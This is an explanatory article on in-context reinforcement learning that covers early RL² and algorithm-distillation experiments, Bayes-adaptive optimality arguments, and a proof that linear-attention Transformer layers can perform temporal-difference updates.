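# In-context reinforcement learning as a minimiser of ordinary reinforcement learning losses: the hypothesis and the proofs

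## What is in-context reinforcement learning, and what is the hypothesis?

In-context reinforcement learning is the ability of a trained neural network to improve at a new task using only the data in its input, while its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Reinforcement learning, or RL, is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Normally, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters so that actions that led to reward become more likely, and if the task changes, this adjustment usually has to start again. After training on many tasks, however, some networks can improve at an unfamiliar task as they attempt it, with their parameters frozen.

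During the new task, the network receives a changing context as extra input, typically the record of states, actions and rewards so far. Performance rises as information about the task accumulates in the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "in-context improvement". The parameters don't change, so the improvement has to come from the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. The usual explanation is that the forward pass carries out some RL algorithm on the context.

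This is puzzling because researchers trained many of these networks with ordinary RL methods, which reward good actions or accurate predictions and don't explicitly require a learning algorithm. To explain it, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proposed in *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that parameters that give a network this ability minimise the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

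### The early experiments

Two groups reported in-context reinforcement learning in November 2016, before it had that name. Both used recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next.

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, divided training into trials. In each trial, the network played several episodes of a randomly drawn task, receiving as input the state, the last action, the last reward and a flag for the end of an episode. The hidden state carried over between episodes of one trial but not between trials. They trained the network with trust region policy optimisation, an off-the-shelf method, to maximise the total discounted reward over a whole trial. An agent can do well on this objective even if it uses early episodes to find out what the task is, provided it uses that knowledge later. The name refers to a slow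 RL algorithm, which adjusts the weights over many trials, and a fast one, held in the hidden state, which adapts within a single trial.

They tested it on bandit problems, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several slot-machine arms with unknown payout probabilities. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, the trained network collected 83.5 units of reward on average. Random pulling collected 49.9, the standard algorithm UCB1 collected 82.4, and the Gittins index, a method derived from Bayesian theory, collected 82.8. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9, less than the 463.7 collected by the Gittins index.

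*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) trained a network on 20,000 episodes of a two-armed bandit, set the learning rate to zero, and ran it on 300 new episodes. The best runs lost less reward to bad pulls than UCB or Thompson sampling, another standard method, though more than the Gittins index. When the reward was removed from the network's input and the other inputs were kept, it performed at chance. So the frozen network's success depended on the rewards it was receiving at the time, as one would expect if it was learning from them.

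*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name. Its method runs an ordinary RL algorithm on many tasks and saves each complete learning history, from poor early performance to competence. A Transformer (the architecture behind most language models) then learns to predict the next action in those histories. With its weights frozen, the trained Transformer explored and improved by trial and error in a new task. The context had to be long enough to show improvement from one episode to another. In a grid-world search task, near-optimal learning needed a context of two to four episodes. A comparison network trained only on expert play mostly failed to explore or learn.

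One of their tests comes up often in later arguments. In the 10-armed bandits used for training, the rewarding arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time. At test they were even-numbered 95% of the time, but the distilled network still did nearly as well as UCB. Wang, Chandra and Zhang cite this reversal to argue that memory of the training tasks cannot explain in-context RL.

The argument is fair for that network. But Laskin and colleagues also ran an RL² network on the same bandits, and it did much better on new problems of the familiar kind than on the reversed ones. RL² trains networks with an ordinary RL objective, which is the case the hypothesis is about. Moeini and colleagues mention a more modest explanation of the early networks that would fit this result, in which the network identifies the training task most like the new one and acts as if it were in that task. They think more recent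 networks do something more general, and they list the reason as an open problem. So improvement with context shows that a network uses the context, but leaves open whether it runs anything recognisable as an RL algorithm.

### Estimating values

Explaining what "an RL algorithm in the forward pass" would mean requires an algorithm simple enough to write down. At time $t$ an agent in state $S_t$ takes an action $A_t$ according to its policy $\pi$, receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. Control means finding a policy that yields a lot of reward. Policy evaluation means estimating how much reward a given policy will yield from each state.

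With the policy fixed, one can average over the actions:

$$p(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,p(s'\mid s,a),\qquad r(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a).$$

What remains is a Markov reward process (MRP): a set of states, the transition probabilities $p$, the rewards $r$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (A full specification also gives the distribution of the starting state.) Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards,

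$$v(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R_{t+1}\,\Big|\,S_0=s\Big],$$

and it satisfies a consistency condition, the Bellman equation: the value of a state equals its reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state.

An agent ultimately has to act, and policy evaluation helps it find a better way to do so. Given the values of a policy, one can compute a better policy, evaluate that one, and repeat until the policy is optimal. Policy evaluation is also much easier to analyse than control, and most of the proofs relevant to the hypothesis are about it.

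With many states, one approximates the value function. The simplest way describes each state by a vector of features $\phi(s)$ and estimates its value as $\hat v_w(s)=w^\top\phi(s)$, where $w$ is a vector of weights to learn. Monte Carlo learning waits for the return $G(S_t)$, the discounted sum of rewards that actually followed the state, and moves the estimate towards it:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\big(G(S_t)-w_t^\top\phi(S_t)\big)\phi(S_t),$$

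with $\alpha_t$ a small step size. Temporal difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, does not wait. It uses one reward and fills in the rest with its own current estimate for the next state:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha_t\,\delta_t\,\phi(S_t),\qquad \delta_t=y_t-w_t^\top\phi(S_t),\qquad y_t=R_{t+1}+\gamma w_t^\top\phi(S_{t+1}).$$

Here $y_t$ is the target and $\delta_t$ is the TD error, the target minus the current estimate. Suppose each state has its own weight, the current state's estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the next state's estimate is 6 and $\gamma=0.9$. The TD error is $1+5.4-5=1.4$, and a step size of 0.1 moves the estimate to 5.14. If the return later turned out to be 8, Monte Carlo would have moved the estimate to 5.3.

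### Why TD is not gradient descent

Monte Carlo learning is, on average, gradient descent on the mean squared value error, $\sum_s\mu(s)\big(v(s)-\hat v_w(s)\big)^2$, where $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time the process spends in state $s$. TD learning is not gradient descent on a loss in this sense, which matters for any claim that something "minimises the TD loss".

Take the obvious candidate, half the squared TD error, $\tfrac12\delta_t^2$. The weights appear in it twice, once in the estimate for the current state and once in the estimate for the next. Gradient descent would therefore move the weights by

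$$\alpha_t\,\delta_t\,\big(\phi(S_t)-\gamma\phi(S_{t+1})\big).$$

This is a different algorithm, the residual gradient method. TD leaves out the second term, treating the target as a constant even though the target depends on the same weights, so textbooks call TD a semi-gradient method. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) explains that each TD step does descend a loss whose target is frozen at the current weights. The target changes after the step, so the next step descends a slightly different loss.

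In general, TD is not gradient descent on any function. *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting* (Liu and Olshevsky, 2020) gives a short argument. For any gradient, the sensitivity of component $i$ to weight $j$ must equal the sensitivity of component $j$ to weight $i$, because mixed partial derivatives agree. The average TD update can break this rule. Consider three states that follow each other in a circle, 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, each with its own weight. The update for state 1 depends on the estimate for state 2, with a sensitivity of $\gamma/3$. The update for state 2 depends on the estimate for state 3 but not on the estimate for state 1, so the sensitivity in the other direction is zero.

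TD works well in practice despite this, and Liu and Olshevsky explain why for linear estimates. On average, the update makes as much progress towards the solution as the gradient of a certain convex function would. That guarantee does not extend to nonlinear estimates, where TD can diverge, and a Transformer's output is a nonlinear function of its parameters. We therefore have to choose a loss before we can ask which parameters minimise it in TD training. Wang, Chandra and Zhang choose the size of the average update, which is zero when training leaves the parameters unchanged on average.

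### Transformers, as far as needed

A Transformer takes in a matrix, the prompt, and changes it layer by layer. For policy evaluation, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, write the data like this:

$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_0&\cdots&\phi_{m-1}&\phi_q\\ \gamma\phi_1&\cdots&\gamma\phi_m&0\\ R_1&\cdots&R_m&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

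Each of the first $m$ columns holds one observed transition: the features of a state, the discounted features of the next state, and the reward. These columns are the context. The last column is the query, the state whose value the network should estimate. Its bottom entry starts at zero, and the network builds up its estimate there.

Attention is the operation that lets columns exchange information. The standard form is

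$$W_v Z\,\mathrm{softmax}\big(Z^\top W_k^\top W_q Z\big),$$

where $W_v$, $W_k$ and $W_q$ are parameter matrices. The product inside the brackets gives a score for every pair of columns. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and each column then receives a weighted mixture of the others' contents. Softmax makes proofs difficult, so most of the theory drops it. What is left is linear attention. With two parameter matrices $P$ and $Q$, a layer adds to each column $z_j$ the quantity

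$$P\sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\,\big(z_i^\top Q\,z_j\big).$$

The sum runs over only the context columns, because a fixed mask stops the query from influencing anything else. The estimate is the bottom entry of the query column after the last layer, with its sign flipped by convention.

The name "linear" is a little misleading, since each layer multiplies three copies of the prompt together. But the layer uses only sums and products, so one can follow the computation by hand. Its sum over transitions resembles a TD update summed over a batch of transitions. Wang, Blaser and colleagues proved that for certain $P$ and $Q$ the two match exactly, so each layer performs one TD step on the context.

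### Supervised and reinforcement pretraining

Researchers have produced in-context RL in two quite different ways, and the hypothesis concerns only one of them.

Algorithm distillation is an example of supervised pretraining. Its loss is

$$-\sum_t \log P_\theta\big(a_t\mid h_{t-1},o_t\big),$$

summed over all the recorded histories, where $a_t$ is the action that the source algorithm took, $h_{t-1}$ is everything that came before and $o_t$ is the current observation. To predict the actions of a learner that keeps improving, the network has to capture how it improves. If the result behaves like an RL algorithm, that is what the training asked for. The approach still dominates: according to *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026), existing methods mainly train Transformers to predict behaviour, which leaves the learned policy dependent on the quality of the recorded actions.

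Reinforcement pretraining has no such teacher. RL² is one example, with its standard policy optimiser. For policy evaluation, one can train a Transformer with TD itself. Write $\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s;C)$ for the network's estimate of the value of state $s$ given context $C$. Training draws many random MRPs and repeatedly applies

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\big(r(s)+\gamma\,\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s';C)-\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s;C)\big)\nabla_\theta\mathrm{TF}_\theta(s;C).$$

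This is the ordinary TD update with a context added to the input. It trains the network to produce good value estimates without specifying how to compute them. There may be two TD algorithms involved. An outer one adjusts $\theta$ during training, and an inner one, if the network learns to implement it, runs through the layers after $\theta$ is frozen.

Moeini and colleagues use this contrast to answer a complaint that in-context RL agents "are explicitly trained to produce this behavior". They accept that the complaint may hold for supervised pretraining but reject it for reinforcement pretraining, where they think the ability truly emerges. The contrast can be overstated, because the RL² objective counts reward over a whole trial in an unknown task and so plainly favours agents that adapt. But the objective doesn't specify how they adapt, and this still needs explaining. Theory has concentrated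 on supervised pretraining, which is the easier case. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) describe the theoretical work on reinforcement pretraining as much thinner. A good deal of that work comes from one group, around Shangtong Zhang at the University of Virginia.

The term is now also used for language models. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) applies it to a frozen language model that receives its own past attempts and their rewards as text, and concludes that the model mostly imitates. The hypothesis does not cover such models, because it is about networks trained with an RL loss across many tasks.

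### The hypothesis

Wang, Chandra and Zhang hypothesise that "the parameters capable of ICRL are minimizers of the pretraining loss", where ICRL is in-context reinforcement learning. If this is true, training can produce ICRL without anyone specifying a learning algorithm, because reducing the loss can lead to parameters that learn from context. Wang, Chandra and Zhang describe their result as initial support from a case study. They show that for linear Transformers trained on policy evaluation, parameters that perform temporal-difference (TD) learning in context are one of the global minimisers, meaning that no other parameters achieve a lower loss.

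They divide the puzzle into how the parameters make in-context RL possible and why such parameters emerge. The second question involves two separate claims, so it helps to ask three questions instead of two.

One can show that such parameters exist by writing down weights and checking what the forward pass computes. Such a construction is little evidence about what training would produce. Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei had earlier constructed Transformers that carry out several known RL algorithms, but Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that there is no evidence that any training would find those weights.

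Weights that implement a reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm may not minimise the loss, because other weights could achieve a lower one, for instance by exploiting some regularity in the training tasks. Whether the algorithm's weights are minimisers depends on the loss, the distribution of tasks and the set of parameters under consideration. A loss can also have many minimisers, and some of them may not learn from context in any interesting sense.

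Training may not reach a minimiser even when one exists, and Duan and colleagues found something close to this in 2016. Their RL-trained network fell short of the Gittins index on the 50-armed bandit, so they trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins index. It then matched the index on new problems. The architecture therefore had parameters that earned roughly 25 more units of reward, but RL training had not found them.

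## Must the best history-dependent policy learn from its context?

The Gittins index, which the RL-trained network failed to match on 50 arms, learns from context by choosing each pull based on the rewards so far. The best policy for a varied set of tasks usually has to do something similar, and one can show this without looking at any network's weights.

Suppose an agent gets 10 pulls in one of two equally likely tasks and doesn't know which. In one task, arm A gives a reward of 1 and arm B gives 0. In the other, the rewards are swapped. A policy without memory averages 0.5 per pull, whatever mixture of A and B it uses, so its expected total is 5. A policy with memory also averages 0.5 on the first pull, but that pull reveals the task. It can then choose the arm that gives 1 on each of the remaining nine pulls, for an expected total of 9.5.

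Exploring sacrifices no expected immediate reward here, because A and B look equally good at the start. That changes if we add a safe arm, C, which yields 0.6 in both tasks. Trying A or B first then yields 0.1 less expected immediate reward than C. Over $n$ pulls, C alone yields $0.6n$, while exploring yields an expected $0.5+(n-1)$. C is better for a single pull (0.6 against 0.5), but exploring is better for two pulls (1.5 against 1.2) and for ten (9.5 against 6). So with two or more pulls, the best policy begins with an action that looks worse, even though the objective is total reward, with no bonus for novelty or information.

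The best policy doesn't always learn from its context. If C gave a reward of 0.96, ten pulls would yield 9.6, and the best policy would pull C every time and never find out which task it was in. The best policy has to learn only when different tasks call for different actions and the information can gain more reward in the time available than is lost in getting it.

### The general argument

Suppose nature draws a task $m$ with probability $P(m)$, and the policy chooses each action from the history $h$ of states, actions and rewards so far. Its expected return over $T$ steps is

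$$J(\pi)=\sum_m P(m)\,\mathbb{E}_{m,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

The policy is given $h$ but not $m$, so it must respond the same way in every task that could have produced $h$. The best response depends on how likely each of those tasks is given the history, which is the posterior $P(m\mid h)$ from Bayes' rule. One can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step, where the best action maximises expected reward under the posterior. At the step before, the best action maximises expected reward plus the value of the best final step, averaged over what the agent might observe in between, and so on back to the start.

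A policy that chooses this way after every history is Bayes-optimal, and no other history-dependent policy has a higher expected return. Conversely, any policy that attains this maximum must choose equally good actions after every history it has some chance of encountering, but it can choose any action after other histories.

A Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process puts this calculation in standard form. Its state is a pair: the ordinary state $s$ and a belief $b$, which assigns a probability $b(m)$ to each task. After an action $a$, a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the belief becomes

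$$b'(m)\propto b(m)\,p_m(s',r\mid s,a),$$

and the best achievable value with $k$ steps left is

$$V_k(s,b)=\max_a\sum_m b(m)\,\mathbb{E}_m\big[r+V_{k-1}(s',b')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_0=0.$$

In the bandit example there is only one ordinary state, and the belief is a single number, the probability that A is the paying arm. Once the agent knows the answer, $k$ pulls are worth $k$. Before that,

$$V_k(\tfrac12)=\max\big\{\tfrac12+(k-1),\;\;0.6+V_{k-1}(\tfrac12)\big\}.$$

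The left-hand option is to try A or B, and the right-hand option is to pull C, which leaves the belief unchanged. Information affects the choice only through the value of the next belief, so exploration needs no separate reward.

This also explains how a network with frozen parameters can learn. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that the Bayes-optimal policy is adaptive with respect to the original task, but depends only on the current state once the state includes the belief, so the rule stays fixed while the belief changes. Gathering information can hurt early performance. In an example from *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a racing driver brakes a few times to find out how slippery the track is, and so loses time in the first race.

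According to *VariBAD* (2019), planning in a Bayes-adaptive process is computationally intractable for all but the smallest tasks. One way to avoid this problem is to train a network on many sampled tasks.

### Why training on many tasks approximates Bayesian inference

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave the standard account in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They consider memory-based meta-learning methods, such as RL², in which a network with memory trains on many tasks and then adapts to new ones using only its memory.

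Prediction is the simplest case. Training draws a task $\theta$ from $P(\theta)$ and then a sequence $\tau$ from that task. The loss is $-\log\pi(\tau)$, where $\pi(\tau)$ is the probability that the network assigned to the sequence. Since the loss depends on $\tau$ but not on $\theta$, its average is

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log\pi(\tau),\qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

This is smallest when $\pi=P$. The best prediction of the next observation is therefore

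$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t}),$$

where each task's prediction counts in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network. Among the training sequences that begin in a particular way, the tasks already occur in their posterior proportions, and the network only has to fit the data.

For a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, the best predicted probability of heads after $n_H$ heads and $n_T$ tails is $(n_H+1)/(n_H+n_T+2)$. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so an ideal memory needs only the two counts. Ortega and colleagues describe the ideal network as a state machine whose states are such summaries, called sufficient statistics. They trained a recurrent network with 20 memory cells on sequences of 10 tosses. When they plotted its memory states in two dimensions, the states formed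 a lattice very like the one the theory predicts. But making the summary more compact doesn't lower the loss, so a network can also keep details it doesn't need.

Choosing actions is harder, because the data depend on the policy and there may be no record of the right actions. If an expert's action for each task is available, the network can learn to predict it. It then performs Thompson sampling, which draws a task according to its posterior probability and acts as the expert would in that task. This is generally not Bayes-optimal. In the example, no expert who knew the task would pull C, so an imitator with a single pull would earn 0.5 on average when 0.6 was available.

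A network trained only on rewards can learn the value of each action by temporal difference learning, while the training procedure gradually makes its actions less random. The optimum of that procedure is the Bayes-optimal policy. Part of the hypothesis about minimisers is therefore close to a theorem for control. If a network can represent every history-dependent policy, then every parameter setting that maximises expected return makes it behave as a learner wherever learning increases that return.

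Ortega and colleagues also argue that this kind of training can happen by accident, even with data from only one source. A network with finitely many memory states must return to some state repeatedly if it reads a long enough stream. Each return in effect starts a new sequence, with the condition of the source at that moment serving as the task. This makes it hard to control what the network learns to adapt to, which they regard as an open problem in AI safety.

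### Do trained networks behave this way?

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks simple enough to compute the exact optimum. In ten, the network predicted the next item in a random sequence of coin tosses, draws from three categories, or numbers from exponential or Gaussian distributions. The other four were two-armed bandits, two with win-or-lose rewards and two with Gaussian rewards. Each episode lasted 20 steps and began with a fresh draw of the task's parameters.

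They trained recurrent networks for 10 million steps on each prediction task and 100 million on each bandit, with ten runs per task. The bandit networks maximised discounted reward, with a discount factor of 0.95, using an ordinary policy-gradient method. (The objective included a small entropy term, a common device for keeping actions varied during training, so it wasn't quite pure reward.)

On prediction tasks, they gave the network and the Bayes-optimal predictor the same observations and summed the Kullback-Leibler divergences between their predicted distributions. Bandits can have several optimal policies, so for those tasks they compared rewards instead. Over 500 episodes per task, the trained networks were almost indistinguishable from the optimum. In the example episodes, the networks continued to match it for 30 steps, though they had trained on only 20.

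They then asked whether the network and the Bayes-optimal agent also compute in the same way. In computer science, one machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's while preserving transitions and outputs. Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to find approximate translations in both directions. The recurrent networks' memory held 64 numbers for prediction and 512 for bandits. Compressing it to the two to four dimensions that the optimal agent needs preserved 88% to 97% of the variance.

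The Bayes-optimal agent simulated the trained networks well, with little error in either states or outputs. When the networks simulated the Bayes-optimal agent, the outputs often differed, probably because the networks store more information than they need. For example, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same state in the optimal predictor but may lead to two different states in the network, and a translation from the predictor's states to the network's can map each state to only one.

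The one-way match is weaker than the word "implement" in the title suggests. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks' states translated well into the optimal agent's. A large random recurrent network tends to preserve its input history in some form, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that history. So most of the evidence for a shared structure comes from the outputs, and it holds mainly in one direction.

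The ten training runs differed early on, but all converged on Bayes-optimal behaviour. Mikulik and colleagues conclude that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of the meta-learning dynamics, meaning that training stops changing the behaviour once it is Bayes-optimal. This conclusion rests on behaviour observed in small tasks, so it doesn't settle which weights, if any, a training rule would leave unchanged.

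### Exploration from a greedy objective

None of these bandits had a safe arm. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) proposed three conditions for exploration to appear without a bonus: the task must recur, so that information stays useful; the agent must remember earlier episodes; and training must credit early actions for later rewards.

They adapted Llama 3.2 3B, a pretrained language model, to estimate the value of each action, and trained it with deep Q-learning, a standard value-based RL method. The tasks were three-armed bandits and a gridworld in which the agent earns more for reaching a goal sooner. Each task lasted for a random number of episodes, called a block, before another replaced it. The table gives the total reward per block, scaled so that random actions score 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1.

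| Condition varied | Setting | Bandit | Gridworld |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean episodes per block | 30 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 10 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| | 3 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| | 1 | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| Context length in tokens | 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| | 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| | 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| | 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| | 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

With long blocks and a long context, the model beat Thompson sampling on the bandits, 0.704 to 0.614. With no recurrence or too little memory, it did no better than random action. This fits the Bayes-optimality argument, since an agent gains nothing from information it can't reuse or remember.

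Rentschler and Roberts found less support for their third condition. When they set the discount factor between episodes to zero, so that training ignored all later episodes, the bandit agent still explored and performed about as well. In the gridworld, the score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, still well above random. They suggest that the Transformer's value estimates vary with irrelevant details of the context, much as random samples would, and that acting on these estimates resembles Thompson sampling. They acknowledge that this mechanism lacks a theoretical basis.

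Short-sighted behaviour may explain part of the bandit result. If the arms look alike at first, an arm that has just given no reward looks worse than an untried one, so even an agent that considers only its next reward will switch. If there were a safe arm with a reward of 0.6, an accurate short-sighted agent would stay with it. So the third condition should still matter whenever exploring means giving up immediate reward.

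The training data also made the task easier, because Rentschler and Roberts trained the model on records of uniformly random actions, so it never had to explore to obtain informative data. They recommend that designers focus on memory and varied tasks instead of exploration bonuses. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) are less willing to give up bonuses. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, they combined bonuses with several kinds of memory in three environments. They concluded that the two are complements, because a bonus leads the agent to rewarding states and the agent uses memory to turn that experience into return.

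Exploration does appear to lower success on the first attempt in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025). They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to maximise discounted reward over three successive attempts at a task, with its earlier attempts and written reflections in the context. They also trained the same model with ordinary RL on independent attempts. In the game MineSweeper, the ordinary model succeeded 52.0% of the time on the first attempt and 55.1% within three. The model trained across attempts started lower, at 44.1%, but reached 74.4%. On a simulated shopping site, it rose from 67.8% to 89.1%, while the ordinary model rose from 73.4% to 75.2%. One would expect this pattern if the model trained across attempts used its first attempt partly to gather information.

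### When training misses the optimum

Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, tested RL² on a problem almost identical to the safe-arm problem. One arm always gave a reward of 0.5. The others averaged 0 across bandits, but each bandit reliably had an arm that was better than 0.5, so the best policy over 100 pulls explores first. Four of five RL² runs learned to pull only the safe arm, for a total reward of 50. The average over all five runs was 56.1, compared with 123.3 for Thompson sampling. When the safe arm gave 0 instead, RL² did well, even though the change only removed reward.

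The problem arises early in training, when the network can't yet use what it discovers. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a half-trained network tries A and afterwards pulls the paying arm a fraction $q$ of the time, and the empty one otherwise. Its expected total over ten pulls is $0.5+9q$, which exceeds the safe arm's 6 only if $q$ is above about 0.61. A network that chooses between A and B at random has $q=0.5$, so training pushes it towards C, where it gets no practice at using information. Norman and Clune avoided this by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, then combining them, and their method collected 127.7.

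Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found a subtler failure. In one of their bandits, one of ten arms gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. An eleventh arm gave at most 1, but the size of its reward identified the best arm. RL² learned to pull the informative arm first but did not consistently use the information. A nearly identical network that was also trained to predict its next observation and reward found the optimal policy, so the failure was probably due to the training signal and not the network's capacity.

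Limited capacity can also be the obstacle. Mikulik and colleagues replaced the recurrent memory with a window of recent steps, and short windows badly impaired performance. On some tasks, a window as long as the episode restored almost all of the performance, while on others performance levelled off at a lower level. Ortega and colleagues had assumed that training finds the minimiser, and called this "a very strong assumption".

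### Which algorithm, and which tasks?

A network can reach the optimum without calculating probabilities. In the two-armed example, the rule "repeat the last arm if it gave a reward, otherwise switch" is Bayes-optimal, and a table with four entries could store it. We cannot use expected return to tell that table apart from an optimal network that updates beliefs or runs an RL algorithm.

For value estimation, the Bayesian argument even counts against temporal difference (TD) learning. An estimator that can use any function of the context minimises mean squared error by averaging the true value over the posterior, and a fixed number of TD updates doesn't generally compute that average. So if weights that implement TD minimise a loss, this must be partly because of the choice of loss or the limits of the architecture.

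The argument also does not cover histories that never occur in training, and a Bayes-optimal policy can do badly on unusual histories because it is optimal for the training distribution. In the earlier bandit example, odd-numbered arms were usually the good ones. The best policy for those bandits starts out strongly expecting odd arms to be better, so it should adapt slowly when the pattern reverses, and RL² did much worse in that case. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this as a general trade-off. Methods that learn the whole adaptation procedure can specialise more closely to the training tasks, while methods with a built-in learning rule, such as a policy gradient, tend to cope better with new tasks.

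Some networks do transfer to new tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested their models on two kinds of household task absent from training. The model trained across attempts succeeded 81.0% of the time on one and 50.2% on the other, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for ordinary RL. Bayes-optimality on the training tasks doesn't predict this transfer, which might come from a general-purpose learned algorithm or from useful habits for household tasks.

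## How can a Transformer's forward pass perform temporal difference learning?

The Bayesian argument describes the best behaviour but doesn't show which weights produce it. For value estimation, Wang, Blaser and colleagues supplied weight matrices $P$ and $Q$ with which each layer of a linear-attention Transformer performs one temporal difference (TD) update.

In supervised learning, von Oswald and coauthors had already shown that a layer of linear attention can perform one step of gradient descent on a linear regression problem, according to Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*. That result doesn't cover temporal difference (TD) learning, because TD in general isn't gradient descent on any function.

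### The prompt and the weights

With $d$ features per state and $u$ for the bottom entry, the context and query columns of the prompt are

$$z_i=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_{i-1}\\ \gamma\phi_i\\ u_i\end{bmatrix},\qquad z_q=\begin{bmatrix}\phi_q\\ 0\\ u_q\end{bmatrix}.$$

At the start, $u_i$ is the reward $R_i$ and $u_q$ is zero.

Each layer adds $P\sum_i z_i(z_i^\top Q z_j)$ to column $z_j$, where the mask restricts the sum to the context columns. The in-context TD weights are

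$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}-C^\top&C^\top&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

written in blocks of size $d$, $d$ and 1. The $d\times d$ matrix $C$ is free. Take it to be the identity for now.

Multiplying a column by $P$ erases everything except its bottom entry, so a layer can write only to the bottom row. The features therefore stay the same all the way through the network. $Q$ sets how strongly one column influences another:

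$$z_i^\top Q z_j=\phi_{i-1}^\top(\gamma\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}),\qquad z_i^\top Q z_q=-\phi_{i-1}^\top\phi_q.$$

For the query, this is minus the similarity between the query state and the state where transition $i$ began.

### Why one layer is one TD update

Putting the two matrices together, a layer makes these changes to the bottom row:

$$u_j\leftarrow u_j+\Big(\sum_i u_i\phi_{i-1}\Big)^{\!\top}(\gamma\phi_j-\phi_{j-1}),\qquad u_q\leftarrow u_q-\Big(\sum_i u_i\phi_{i-1}\Big)^{\!\top}\phi_q.$$

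The same vector, $\sum_i u_i\phi_{i-1}$, appears in both. Let $w_l$ be the running total of this vector over the first $l$ layers, starting from $w_0=0$. Adding up the changes then gives the bottom row after $l$ layers:

$$u_j^{(l)}=R_j+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_j-w_l^\top\phi_{j-1},\qquad u_q^{(l)}=-w_l^\top\phi_q.$$

The first expression is exactly the TD error of transition $j$ when $w_l$ supplies the value estimates. The next layer adds $\sum_i u_i^{(l)}\phi_{i-1}$ to the running total, so

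$$w_{l+1}=w_l+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(R_i+\gamma w_l^\top\phi_i-w_l^\top\phi_{i-1}\big)\phi_{i-1}.$$

This is a TD update summed over all transitions in the context, with a step size of 1. The rewards in the original prompt are TD errors, because the TD error equals the reward when the value estimate is zero everywhere. Each layer replaces the TD errors of one estimate with those of the next.

The derivation also explains the sign flip and the mask. The query column has the same form as a transition with no reward into a state with zero features. The TD error of such a transition is the negative of the value estimate for the query state, so the output's sign must be flipped. Without the mask, from the second layer on, the network would treat this made-up transition as real data and pull the query's value towards zero.

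The weight vector $w_l$ is not stored anywhere, either as a parameter, since $P$ and $Q$ are fixed, or as an entry in the prompt. The bottom row contains only the TD errors and one value estimate, which depend on $w_l$. To recover $w_l$, one would run the network on several query states and solve for it. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) gives a later construction in which the prompt includes the current weight vector and the network outputs the updated one.

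Wang, Blaser and colleagues also checked the algebra numerically. They compared the Transformer's output with a separate TD calculation, using random prompts and random matrices $C$. After 40 layers, the two differed by only about $10^{-10}$, which the researchers attribute to rounding.

### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states, A and B, and each leads to A or B with probability 0.5. Being in A gives a reward of 1, being in B gives 0, and the discount factor is 0.5. The two values must satisfy

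$$v(A)=1+0.5\cdot\frac{v(A)+v(B)}{2},\qquad v(B)=0.5\cdot\frac{v(A)+v(B)}{2},$$

which gives $v(A)=1.5$ and $v(B)=0.5$.

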